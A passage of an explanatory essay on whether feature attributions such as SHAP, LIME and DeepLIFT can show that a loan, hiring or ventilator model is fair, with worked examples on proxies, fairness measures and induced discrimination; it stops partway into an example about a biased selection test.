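# Using explanations to assure that a model is fair, and how they can mislead policy makers

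## Sensitive attributes, measures of fairness and feature attributions

A feature attribution explains a machine-learning model's output by giving each input a number for its contribution. Lenders, hospitals, employers and courts use such models to help decide who gets a loan, extra treatment, an interview or bail, and many of the models are too complex for anyone to follow. Some researchers, developers and regulators use attributions to look for discrimination. They take a large number beside "sex" or "ethnicity" as a sign that the model relies on that characteristic, and a number near zero as a sign that it does not. Someone choosing between two models may then prefer the one with the smaller number. The confidence this practice can justify depends on the definition of fairness and on how the numbers are produced.

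### A bank's loan model

Suppose a bank wants a model to help with loan applications. The bank has records of past borrowers, including whether they repaid, and a learning algorithm finds patterns that connect repayment with what the bank knew about each person beforehand. The resulting model takes a list of *inputs* (also called features) for a new applicant and returns a number between 0 and 1, the approval probability. The bank lends when this number is 0.65 or more. A real model would have dozens of inputs, but two, income and sex, are enough to show most of what matters.

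A *sensitive attribute*, also called a protected attribute, is a characteristic, such as sex, where treating people unequally because of it is legally or morally suspect. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits creditors from discriminating based on race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls the precaution of deleting sex from the inputs "fairness through unawareness" and considers it ineffective, because other inputs usually carry the same information. An input that is statistically related to a sensitive attribute and can stand in for it is called a *proxy*. Occupation, weekly working hours and shopping history can all be proxies for sex. A full browsing history can reveal sex with considerable accuracy, even though a visit to one website may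 barely shift the odds that the visitor is a woman. If sex helps to predict repayment in the old records, an algorithm without access to sex will tend to find a substitute among the remaining inputs because that improves accuracy, even if no one intends it.

A *policy maker* must then approve or reject the model. By policy maker we mean anyone who decides which models an organisation may use and on what terms, such as a financial regulator, a legislator, a public agency or the bank's own board. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) points out that regulatory agencies are responsible for approving a system even though they neither use it nor are subject to its predictions. They need *assurance*, which is confidence in a claim about the system, justified by argument and evidence. Here the claim is that the loan model is fair, which can have several conflicting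 meanings.

### Measures of who gets the loan

Write $A$ for the applicant's sex, $\hat{Y}$ for the bank's decision (1 for a loan, 0 for a refusal) and $Y$ for what the applicant would do with a loan (1 for repaying it, 0 for defaulting). *Demographic parity* holds when men and women receive loans at the same rate:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=\text{man}) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=\text{woman})$$

The vertical bar means "given that". Auditors usually report how far a model falls short of parity, either as the difference between the two rates or as their ratio. A legal example of the ratio comes from American guidelines on employee selection, which require the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group to be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*).

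Hardt and colleagues have two objections to demographic parity. A bank could choose men for their creditworthiness, choose women carelessly, and still satisfy demographic parity if it approves the same percentage of each. And if men and women repay at different rates, even a model that predicted every repayment correctly would violate it.

Their alternative is to compare people who would behave alike. *Equal opportunity* holds when, among applicants who would repay, the same share of each group gets a loan:

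$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=\text{man}, Y=1) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=\text{woman}, Y=1)$$

*Equalised odds* is stricter because it keeps the condition above and adds the same condition for applicants who would default ($Y=0$), so the bank must wrongly approve them at the same rate in both groups. A perfect predictor satisfies both measures. Both measures depend on $Y$, which the bank knows only imperfectly because it does not observe whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. The repayment records may also reflect earlier injustice, in which case $Y$ is a poor stand-in for merit.

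These measures usually cannot all hold when the outcome that the model predicts is more common in one group than in another. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women would repay. In both groups, the model approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would default.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
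| Approved, would repay | 48 | 32 |
| Approved, would default | 8 | 12 |
| Approved in total | 56 | 44 |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 86% | 73% |

Equalised odds holds exactly. Demographic parity does not, since men's approval rate is 12 percentage points higher, and the ratio of the two rates, 0.79, would narrowly fail a four-fifths rule. The algebra is short. Let $t$ be the share of repayers whom the model approves, $f$ the share of defaulters whom it approves, and $p$ the share of a group that would repay. The group's approval rate is $tp + f(1-p)$. If $t$ and $f$ are the same for both sexes, the gap between the rates is

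$$(t-f)(p_{\text{men}} - p_{\text{women}}) = (0.8-0.2)(0.6-0.4) = 0.12$$

The gap disappears only if the groups repay at the same rate or if $t=f$, and a model with $t=f$ is no better than chance at separating repayers from defaulters.

Demographic parity and the weaker measure, equal opportunity, can both hold if the bank lends to some people who would default. It could approve the 48 men and 32 women who would repay, along with 16 women who would default, and refuse every man who would default. Each group would then get 48 loans, though it is debatable whether the extra loans would help the 16 women.

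Calibration is a further measure of fairness, and requires that a given approval probability correspond to the same repayment rate in both groups. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) restates the general result that demographic parity, equalised odds and calibration cannot all hold when the underlying rates differ between groups. A policy maker who asks for "a fair model" without naming a measure therefore leaves that choice, the most contested part of the decision, to whoever runs the test.

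### Process fairness and outcome fairness

All of these measures concern *outcome fairness*, which is about how decisions and errors are distributed among groups. An auditor can calculate demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds from a table of decisions, repayments and sexes without seeing the model's inputs. Hardt and colleagues call such measures "oblivious" and constructed two cases to show their limits. In the first, the most accurate score combines a record of financial activity with the sensitive attribute, so two people with the same record can get different scores. In the second, the most accurate score is the applicant's wealth, which alone determines the chance of repayment. Only the first appears to profile applicants directly. Yet scores, repayments and group membership have exactly the same joint distribution in both cases, so no oblivious test can distinguish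 them.

*Process fairness* is the fairness of how a decision is made, including what information it uses. It has stricter and looser versions. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) gives an example from hiring, where under a looser version the process is unfair if changing the applicant's race would change the decision, and under a stricter version it is unfair if race is an input at all.

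In an early attempt to measure process fairness, Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2018) defined it as the fraction of users who consider the use of every one of a model's inputs fair. *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) objects that this definition leaves out what the model does with its inputs, and that a model can take in a sensitive attribute without having an unfair decision process. For example, a loan model might take sex as an input but give it no weight. The paper instead proposes consistency, meaning that the logic of the decision should be the same across individuals or groups.

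Wang and colleagues use feature attributions to test for consistency. They pair each person with the most similar person in the other group, compute attributions for both, and test whether the two sets of attributions differ. Popoola and Sheppard give an example of a difference that such a test should catch. Two loan applicants are identical except for their group, and the model approves both, but the attributions show a heavier penalty for debt for one applicant and a larger reward for income for the other.

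In practice, a model can also produce equal outcomes through a process that treats groups unequally. Wang and colleagues trained models on one synthetic and six real-world datasets. When the data were biased and they trained a model to meet demographic parity, the model reached parity by favouring the disadvantaged group in its decision process, which offset the bias in the data. People will disagree about whether that is a defect or a remedy, but a policy maker should know whether a piece of evidence is about fairness of process or fairness of outcome. Attributions describe what the model does with its inputs, so they are primarily evidence about process.

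### How feature attributions work

A *local* explanation concerns a single prediction, such as one applicant's approval probability, while a *global* explanation concerns the whole model. Most attribution methods start with local explanations.

Attributions based on gradients take the least computation. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay the same. Wang and colleagues used gradients during training because methods that alter inputs and record the effect on the output were too slow to run at every step. Gradients suit income better than sex, because income can change slightly, whereas the bank's records have only two values for sex and no applicant has a value between them.

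*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of one case and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original, and uses the formula's coefficients as the attributions. These are valid only near that case, and Ribeiro and colleagues warn that an input can matter locally but not globally, or the reverse.

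The most influential approach borrows from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley studied how to divide a team's earnings among its players when each player's contribution depends on who else is playing. His solution lets the players join one at a time, notes how much the total rises as each one joins, and averages over every possible order of joining. The average is the player's *Shapley value*. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied the rule to machine learning under the name SHAP. The players are the inputs, and the sum to divide is the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its average output over all applicants. (SHAP is by now a family of methods, and its members can give different numbers for the same model.)

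The Shapley value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here:

- $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, and $S$ is any group of inputs that does not include $i$.
- $v(S)$ is the output one would expect knowing only the inputs in $S$.
- The square bracket is what $i$ adds when it joins $S$.
- The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

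### The calculation for two inputs

The bank's model gives one applicant, a man with a fairly high income, an approval probability of 0.80. The average over all applicants is 0.50. The expected probability would be 0.70 given only his income, and 0.55 given only that he is a man. The attributions have to account for the rise from 0.50 to 0.80, and the two inputs can be introduced in only two orders.

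| Order of joining | Income adds | Sex adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then sex | 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10 |
| Sex, then income | 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25 | 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.05 |
| Average | 0.225 | 0.075 |

Income gets 0.225 and sex gets 0.075, which sum to 0.30. The order in which the inputs are added matters because they interact. Being a man adds more to the model's output for this applicant once the model also has his high income. Shapley values average over both orders to avoid favouring either one.

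The 0.075 does not measure how much the approval probability would fall if the applicant were a woman. Suppose that half the applicants at every income are men. Then the 0.70 expected from income alone is the average of the model's outputs for a man and a woman with that income. The output for the man is 0.80, so the output for the woman must be 0.60. Changing only the applicant's sex would lower the approval probability by 0.20, more than twice what the attribution might suggest, and would take it below the bank's cut-off of 0.65. The attribution is calculated correctly, but it compares this man with an average over both sexes, which halves the 0.20 to 0.10, and then averages that with the 0.05 that sex adds when his income is still unknown.

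Lundberg and Lee justify SHAP with a uniqueness proof. They consider explanations that add up one number per input, and they require three properties. The numbers plus the average output must equal the model's output. Absent inputs must get zero. If a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its attribution must not fall. Only the Shapley values satisfy all three. The proof establishes how to divide the total once someone has defined $v(S)$, but not whether that division is a useful measure of fairness. For example, an attribution of exactly zero for sex would not show that men and women get loans at equal rates.

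The method also takes a lot of computation. The number of possible groups of inputs doubles with each added input, so 20 inputs give more than a million groups. In practice, software therefore estimates the values from a sample.

A global explanation combines the local attributions of many applicants, and the result depends on how they are combined. Lundberg and Lee show that in a linear model with independent inputs, the attribution of an input is its weight times its difference from the average. If being a man adds 0.10 to the approval probability and half the applicants are men, every man gets +0.05 for sex and every woman gets −0.05. The average is zero, although sex affects every decision. Analysts therefore often average the absolute values. *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning* (Begley, Schwedes and colleagues, 2020) describes a different method, which attributes the probability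 that the model gives to the correct answer and averages these attributions over the data. The results show how much each input contributes to accuracy. Begley and colleagues argue that these contributions may be related to fairness but are not enough to understand it.

### Counterfactual explanations

An applicant who has been refused may have little use for a list of contributions. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed instead giving people a *counterfactual explanation*, which is the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the model's decision. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan but would have got it with £45,000. The applicant can use this explanation without understanding the model.

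Finding the smallest change requires a way to compare changes in different inputs, since a thousand pounds of income and a change of sex have no common unit. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each input by how much that input typically varies across people, then adding up the results. This tends to produce explanations that alter only a few inputs. Wachter and colleagues also recommend offering more than one counterfactual, because a decision may have several good ones.

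A woman with the same income as the man whose approval probability was 0.80 would have scored 0.60 and been refused. This counterfactual is direct evidence that the decision depends on sex. It does not by itself prove illegal discrimination, because the law sometimes accepts a justification for using a protected attribute.

An explanation that leaves out race does not show that the model ignores it. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores, using data from which models are known to pick up a bias against black students. They then searched for counterfactuals, the smallest changes that would bring each student's predicted grade to the average. The first search returned impossible values for race, such as 0.3 or −0.4, so they restricted race to the two values in the data. The counterfactuals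 then changed race to white for black students but left it unchanged for white students. An auditor who saw only the white students' explanations would have found no sign of race in them, although the same network produced all the predictions.

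## The argument for choosing between models by their explanations

It is hard to judge when a patient in intensive care can safely come off a mechanical ventilator. McDermid and colleagues trained two neural networks to predict whether a patient would be ready within the next hour, then compared them as a regulator might. One was a convolutional neural network (CNN) and the other a deep neural network of a different design (DNN). They took the data from MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records, and used 1,839 admissions for training, 229 for tuning and 231 for evaluation.

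| | CNN | DNN |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.5% | 87.1% |
| Area under the curve | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Attributions to ethnicity, gender and age | All near zero | Higher for age and gender |

The area under the curve is the chance that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who is ready than to one who is not. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. The DNN is slightly more accurate and the CNN is slightly better at ranking patients, so performance gives little reason to choose one over the other.

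The attributions in the last row come from DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks. It compares each neuron's activity for a patient with its activity for a reference input, which the analyst chooses to represent an uninformative background. It then assigns the differences to the inputs. The calculation took a minute or two on a modest computer.

McDermid and colleagues think regulators should treat this information as critically important when deciding which models to approve. But they warn that it would be "over-simplistic" to infer that the CNN is less biased. Making a model blind to protected characteristics rarely removes the risk of bias, and can increase it. They make the weaker claim that the attributions help healthcare regulators ask the right questions about possible harm to particular groups. They report no error rates by gender, ethnicity or age, so it remains unknown whether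 either network works less well for some patients than for others.

The attributions also differed in a way unrelated to fairness. Both networks gave high importance to a scale of the patient's alertness, but the CNN gave more importance than the other network to the depth of the patient's breaths and the ventilator's mode, which clinicians would normally consider. A regulator could reasonably prefer the CNN for that reason alone, but should keep that reason separate from the question of bias.

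### The argument step by step

The example suggests an argument that applies to loans and hiring as much as to ventilators:

1. The two models perform equally well, so performance gives no reason to prefer either.
2. Feature attributions reveal how much each model relies on sensitive attributes.
3. Relying on a sensitive attribute counts against a model.
4. The regulator therefore has a reason to prefer the model with the smaller attributions to sensitive attributes.

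This is only one reason to prefer a model, and others could outweigh it. But if the models are equal in every other respect, even a weak reason is enough to choose between them, so the argument depends heavily on whether they are equal.

Accuracy and the area under the curve are calculated over all patients together, so two networks with the same scores can make their mistakes on different people. These scores can also be the wrong measure for the job. *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2020) describes a mental health programme that could reach only 200 people at a time and a housing inspectorate that could visit only about 300 buildings a month. Agencies like these need the cases at the top of the list to be right, and two models with the same area under the curve can differ in how often they get those cases right.

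Different models do sometimes perform equally well. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024) note in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* that several acceptable models for the same task may have different explanations, which could let a developer hide fairness problems by choosing among them. A company that knows its regulator prefers small attributions could train many equally accurate models and submit the one with the smallest attribution for gender.

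### Measuring what a model relies on

The best early support for using attributions to detect which inputs a model relies on comes from *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016). The paper gives the example of a hypothetical moving company that helps make its hiring decisions with a model whose inputs include gender and the ability to lift heavy weights. Men can lift more on average, so both inputs correlate with who gets hired, and we can't tell from the correlations which one the model uses.

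An analyst can find out by experiment which attributes the model uses. Suppose the model approves 20% of the women. The analyst replaces each woman's recorded gender with a random value, runs the model again and finds that the number approved has not changed. When the analyst does the same with lifting ability, the number approved rises by 20%, so the model is using lifting ability.

*Quantitative input influence* turns this experiment into a formula:

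$$\iota(i) = Q(X) - Q(X_{-i}U_i)$$

$Q$ is whatever the analyst wants to explain, such as the share of women approved. $X$ is people's real inputs, and $X_{-i}U_i$ is the same inputs with input $i$ replaced by a random draw from the population. The influence of $i$ is the difference this replacement makes to $Q$.

The man in the bank example shows how much the choice of $Q$ matters. The loan model gave him 0.80 and would have given a woman with his income 0.60. The bank lends at 0.65 or more. If half the applicants are men, replacing his sex with that of a random applicant would leave him approved half the time. The influence of sex on his approval is therefore $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, although his Shapley value for sex was only 0.075. Both numbers are correct, but the first measures the influence of sex on the bank's decision and the second measures its influence on the model's output.

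Changing one input at a time can fail to show that a model relies on an input. If a model approves only people who are both old and well paid, changing age alone makes no difference for someone young and badly paid, and neither does changing income alone. Datta and colleagues tested an income model on 19,537 people, and for more than half of them no single input had any influence on the result. They therefore also randomise inputs in groups and use the Shapley value to average what each input adds. If half the population is old, half is well paid and the two are unrelated, randomising both inputs gives the young, badly paid person a 0.25 chance of approval. The Shapley value divides this equally, with 0.125 for each input.

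They then compared influence with correlation on real data. One model predicted people's income from US census records, and the other predicted whether young people had a history of arrest. They trained each model with gender among its inputs and again without it. These are the results for logistic regression, a simple kind of model:

| | With gender | Without gender |
|---|---|---|
| Income: correlation of gender with predictions | 0.218 | 0.215 |
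| Income: influence of gender | 0.036 | 0 |
| Arrests: correlation of gender with predictions | 0.265 | 0.253 |
| Arrests: influence of gender | 0.135 | 0 |

The correlations hardly move, so they are useless for telling which model had gender as an input. Influence separates the models cleanly, and three other kinds of classifier gave the same pattern. (The predictions also went on tracking gender almost as closely after its removal, which is a problem for anyone who wants low influence to mean equal outcomes.)

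In another test, Datta and colleagues planted discrimination in the data. They assigned postcodes to people at random, then rejected every member of the protected group in some fraction of the postcodes. As they increased that fraction, the measured influence of gender rose almost in a straight line. This is good evidence that the measure responds to real reliance on gender, because the right answer was known in advance.

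It is less clear how far this supports the ventilator comparison. DeepLIFT's results depend on the reference input, not on how the prediction changes when a patient's gender is replaced with random values, so an attribution near zero is a different finding from an influence of zero.

A regulator also has to draw a conclusion about the whole model from explanations of single predictions. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, examined this step with a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. In one sentence, SHAP gave the word "memorable" an attribution of 0.48. More positive words, such as "flawless", had attributions at least that high only 3.1% of the time. A range that covered about 90% of their attributions had to run from −0.01 to 1, which is too wide to be informative. *EXSUM* mentions non-discrimination against a protected class as one of the general conclusions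 people draw from such explanations. A near-zero attribution for gender in a few patients would be weak evidence for it.

Averaging over all patients avoids relying on a few cases, but positive and negative effects can cancel out, as they did for sex in the loan model. The ventilator charts have bars in both directions, so if each bar is an average over patients, a bar near zero for gender could mean that the network ignores gender, or that it raises the prediction for men and lowers it for women.

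### Why reliance might count against a model

We can know that a model uses gender without knowing whether it should. McDermid and colleagues distinguish descriptions of how a model reached a prediction from reasons that would justify the prediction, and say that explanation methods supply only descriptions. A network gives weight to an input because doing so made it more accurate in training. The people who built the network and those who approve it have to judge whether that reason is acceptable.

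One reason to choose between models by their explanations is that the law distinguishes *disparate treatment*, which means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, from *disparate impact*, which means that a practice that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage. Two models for the moving company could hire exactly the same people, one by using lifting ability and the other by using gender. As Datta and colleagues point out, the company might be able to defend the first as a business necessity. Comparing hiring rates could not tell the two models apart, so a regulator who cares about this distinction needs evidence of what each one uses.

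Deck and colleagues trace much of the research on attributions and fairness to disparate treatment and fairness through unawareness. Some articles even define an algorithm as fair if it does not explicitly use protected attributes.

Process fairness gives a broader reason to choose between models by their explanations. In slides for *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues distinguish an unfair outcome, such as granting bail to high-risk white defendants while denying it to low-risk black defendants, from an unfair process, such as granting bail because of the criminal history of the defendant's father. The father's record is not normally a legally protected attribute, so a regulator who checked only those attributes would miss it. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles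 and colleagues therefore surveyed people about what they consider fair in predicting criminal risk, instead of prescribing it.

*Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (2022) attempts to build the idea into training. It uses measures such as SHAP to limit the influence of a protected attribute while preserving the influence of the other inputs. Without that second constraint, the algorithm could shift weight to proxies for the protected attribute.

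Someone who accepts that process matters may still think that looking at which inputs a model uses is too narrow a test of whether its process is fair. Deck and colleagues cite the psychologist Gerald Leventhal, whose 1980 account of fair procedures lists consistency, accuracy, ethicality, representativeness, the suppression of bias and correctability. Attributions may sometimes help suppress bias, but correctability requires something quite different, such as a way to appeal. A more direct objection is that using a sensitive attribute can sometimes make a model fairer to a disadvantaged group.

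### What policy makers use explanations for

Amarasinghe and colleagues list five uses of explanations in public policy, drawing on more than a hundred projects with government agencies and non-profits. Their example is the early intervention systems that some American police departments use to predict which officers are most at risk of an adverse incident, such as unjustified use of force. The department can then offer those officers training, counselling or a change of duties.

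| Use | Who needs the explanation | Police example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding errors in the model | Developers | The model is using the result of an investigation that would not yet be available when it makes a prediction |
| Trust and adoption | Policy makers, regulators and staff who act on predictions | A ranking officer sees which factors raise risk scores |
| Deciding whether to intervene | Staff who act on predictions | Internal affairs accepts or overrides the model's warning about an officer |
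| Choosing an intervention | Staff who act on predictions | A run of stressful call-outs suggests a change of duties |
| Recourse | People affected | An officer disputes inaccurate data or takes steps to lower the score |

The list does not include choosing the fairer of two models. Trust and adoption comes closest because it concerns whether an organisation uses a model at all. But its aim is for policy makers to understand the model and trust it enough to use it, whereas a regulator comparing models for bias needs explanations that reduce trust in the worse one. Finding errors is in some ways a better precedent, because developers look for highly predictive inputs that should not be useful, then investigate why they are.

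When Amarasinghe and colleagues reviewed the evidence for these five uses in 2020, they found some evidence that explanations help with finding errors and with recourse, but no well-designed user study that had validated any of the uses. They knew of no trial showing that existing methods help regulators trust models appropriately. They recommended testing explanations on real policy problems, with real data and the people who would use them, and focusing on whether policy outcomes improve rather than on what users think of the explanations.

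McDermid and colleagues also match explanation methods to the people who need them, but the method in their ventilator example is not one they list for a regulator approving a system. For that task, they suggest interpretable models, adversarial examples (small changes to an input that cause a wrong prediction) and the training cases that most influenced the model. They suggest DeepLIFT for explaining individual predictions to users and to the people affected. The mismatch is not a contradiction, because they call these suggestions illustrative and say elsewhere that feature importance can help regulators with approval.

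### Strong and weak claims

The argument for choosing between models belongs to a much larger literature about explanations and fairness. Deck and colleagues searched for articles published from 2016 onwards, narrowed 1,003 records down to 122, and followed citations from those to reach 175. They found seven typical claims about what explanations do:

- They help to achieve fairness, in some unspecified sense.
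- They enable people to report whether a model is fair by a formal measure.
- They enable people to analyse where formal unfairness comes from.
- They enable people to reduce formal unfairness.
- They inform people's own judgements of fairness.
- They make people see a system as fairer.
- They enable people to build their own ideas of fairness into a system.

The ventilator argument depends mainly on the claims about reporting and informing judgement. The claim about perceptions doesn't support it, because people can see an unfair system as fair.

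Of the 175 articles, both supportive and critical, 84 evaluated methods or models on data, 76 were conceptual and only 29, about one in six, studied people. Some did more than one of these. Many of the studies of people were about how fair a system seemed. Tests on data can show that a method detects reliance on gender, as the test with planted discrimination did, but it would take an experiment in which people choose between models to show that a regulator with attributions picks the fairer one.

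Deck and colleagues conclude that many of the claims are vague, lack a moral justification or expect more than the methods can deliver. The boldest claims amount to a *strong thesis*, that explanations can show a model is fair. For example, a 2020 review by Alejandro Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describes explainability as "the capacity to reach and guarantee fairness". Other researchers treat low attributions to sensitive attributes as a guarantee of demographic parity. A simple objection to the strong thesis is that people can understand a model perfectly and still consider it unfair.

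The *weak thesis* is that explanations show where to look. Datta and colleagues claim only this for quantitative input influence, which they call a diagnostic tool and not a definition of fairness. For example, the arrest model predicted an arrest history for a black man born in 1984 who had never smoked or used drugs, and the most influential inputs were his race, birth year and gender. In the income model, marital status influenced the gap between men and women more than any other input, including sex itself, so an auditor who looked only at sex would have missed it.

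Under the weak thesis, a regulator should investigate both ventilator networks. The DNN's attributions are a reason to check whether it makes more mistakes for women or for older patients, and whether there is a clinical reason to use age. The CNN could treat men and women differently even with an attribution of zero for gender, because its inputs include body weight and the depth of each breath, which both tend to be greater in men. A regulator who investigated only the DNN would in effect be accepting the CNN as fair because of its near-zero bars, and so would be relying on the strong thesis.

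Answering these questions requires comparing each network's errors across groups of patients. The comparison could start with the 231 evaluation admissions, although these may include too few patients from some ethnic groups to give a reliable answer.

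## Why relying on a sensitive attribute and producing unfair outcomes are different things

A model can depend on sex in two ways, and either can occur without the other. It has a *functional dependence* on sex if changing the recorded sex, with all other inputs fixed, changes its output. It has a *statistical dependence* on sex if men and women get different distributions of outputs, whatever the cause. Attributions are evidence, sometimes imperfect, about functional dependence, while demographic parity and equal opportunity are about statistical dependence. A near-zero attribution for sex can therefore make a model seem to treat men and women equally when it does not.

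### A loan model that ignores sex

Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for loans. The bank's model has one input, whether the applicant works full time. It approves the 400 men and 200 women who do and rejects everyone else. For both sexes, 90% of full-time workers would repay, compared with 40% of the other applicants.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Would repay | 400 | 300 |
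| Approved | 400 | 200 |
| Approved, would repay | 360 | 180 |
| Approval rate | 80% | 40% |
| Share of repayers approved | 90% | 60% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 90% | 90% |

The bank's model does not use sex as an input, so sex has an attribution of zero, and changing an applicant's sex would never change a decision. Yet men get loans at twice the rate of women. Among applicants who would repay, the bank turns away 120 women and 40 men. The model fails both demographic parity and equal opportunity.

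The bank could reply that the model passes a different test, because its *precision*, the share of approved applicants who repay, is 90% for both sexes. It could also point out that the groups have different *base rates*. Of the men, 80% would repay, compared with only 60% of the women, so even a perfect predictor would have a 20-point gap in approvals. But this model's gap is 40 points, because men and women differ more in full-time work than in repayment.

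Adding sex to the inputs would not help the bank predict repayment once it knows whether someone works full time. The bank could still use sex to equalise the outcomes, but to approve 90% of the women who would repay, it would have to lend to 225 of the 300 women who do not work full time, and 135 of those 225 would default. The bank needs better information about those 300 women, such as their savings or payment history.

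### Fairness through unawareness

Full-time work is a proxy for sex in this example, and the model is a case of fairness through unawareness. The approach fails even though nobody deleted anything to hide discrimination and the proxy predicts repayment.

A proxy can also produce a gap in approval rates much larger than the difference in base rates. Mehrabi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Attributing Fair Decisions with Attention Interventions*, built a synthetic dataset with one proxy, which was equally likely to be 0 or 1. The sensitive attribute matched the proxy 90% of the time. The outcome was favourable 70% of the time when the proxy was 1 and 30% of the time when it was 0. The most accurate model for such data approves everyone whose proxy is 1, rejects everyone else, and ignores the sensitive attribute. It would approve 90% of one group and 10% of the other, an 80-point gap, although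 the true rates of favourable outcomes differ by only 32 points (66% against 34%). The gap grows because the model must output either yes or no, so it treats every 70% chance as a yes and every 30% chance as a no.

Mehrabi and colleagues also switched off inputs one at a time inside a neural network and recalculated the gap between groups. In some cases, a proxy contributed more to the gap than the sensitive attribute did. Popoola and Sheppard call the effect on explanations "correlation laundering", where proxies receive the attribution that would otherwise go to the sensitive attribute.

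Experiments by Wang and colleagues show that the effect on outcomes can be unpredictable when a model stops relying on a sensitive attribute. They trained networks on seven datasets with a penalty for giving different attributions to similar people from different groups. Afterwards, the SHAP values of the sensitive attribute were close to zero on every dataset. On average, the gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions fell from 19 percentage points to 12, and accuracy fell by about one point.

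But on COMPAS, a set of American criminal records that researchers use to study predictions of reoffending, the gap between African-American and other defendants rose slightly, from 23.9 to 26.1 points. The ordinary network's attributions to race had not clearly favoured either group, so there was little reliance to remove. The same was true of a dataset about law students, but there the gap fell from 20 points to 6. Since the penalty applied to every input's attributions, the improvement may have come from changes in how the network used inputs other than race. A regulator could not have predicted either result from the attributions to race.

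The synthetic data isolate the role of base rates. A network with a perfect score for process fairness still had a gap of 22 points when 65% of one group and 35% of the other had the favourable outcome. The gap was about 1 point when that outcome was equally common in both groups.

### How removing an attribute shifts its influence to other inputs

Deleting a sensitive attribute can change what a model does with the inputs that remain. *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, by Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra, works through a case in which loan officers set interest rates by this rule:

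$$y = \beta_0 - x_1 - z$$

Here $y$ is the interest rate, $\beta_0$ is a fixed base rate, $x_1$ is the applicant's salary relative to the average, and $z$ is race, which is positive for white applicants and negative for everyone else. The officers discriminate directly, because a white applicant pays less than a non-white applicant with the same salary. They ignore $x_2$, the wealth of the applicant's neighbourhood.

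A model trained on these decisions with race among its inputs will reproduce the rule. Suppose the bank deletes race and trains again. Assume for simplicity that every variable has an average of zero and the same spread, that salary is unrelated to race and neighbourhood, and that neighbourhood wealth has a correlation of $r$ with race. The new model is:

$$\hat{y} = \beta_0 - x_1 - r x_2$$

Neighbourhood now affects the interest rate, though it never affected the officers' decisions. This is a form of *redlining*, in which some American banks refused loans to racial groups based on where they lived. Grabowicz and colleagues call it *induced discrimination* when removing a protected attribute changes the influence of inputs associated with it.

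The remaining gap in interest rates between racial groups is $r^2$ times the original, because the groups' neighbourhoods differ by $r$ times as much as their values of $z$, and the model multiplies that difference by $r$ again. When the correlation $r$ is 0.5, a quarter of the gap remains, and when it is 0.9, 81% does. Race gets an attribution of zero in either case. An auditor will see the attribution to neighbourhood but cannot tell from it whether neighbourhood predicts something relevant to the loan or merely stands in for race.

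The paper's remedy is to train the model with race as an input and remove its influence afterwards. For each applicant, the bank runs the model once for each race in the population and averages the predictions. In the example, this leaves $\beta_0 - x_1$, so neither race nor neighbourhood has any effect. This method requires the bank to collect data on race, which some laws would restrict and many customers would resist.

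Simulations showed the same pattern. As an input became more correlated with the protected attribute, models trained without the attribute relied on that input more, while the averaging method kept the input's influence steady. Some methods designed to equalise outcomes also induced discrimination. In one simulation, neither the protected attribute nor another input affected the true outcome, yet these methods began to use that other input as its correlation with the protected attribute rose, because it could help them offset the gap between the groups.

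The researchers then compared methods on real data, including COMPAS and a set of German credit records. Most of the established fairness methods produced smaller gaps in favourable decisions than the averaging method did. But these methods were less accurate, and they either relied on the protected attribute or changed the influence of inputs related to it. So the method that removed race's influence most carefully did not produce the most equal outcomes. The evidence is limited because all the models were simple logistic ones and the researchers had removed 500 favourable records of African-Americans from COMPAS to make the racial bias easier to see.

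### A test that underrates women

Relying on a sensitive attribute can also make outcomes fairer. Suppose an employer selects applicants with a test. Ability is spread evenly from 0 to 100 among both men and women, and anyone with an ability of at least 60 can do the job. The test scores men correctly but scores every woman 10 points too low.

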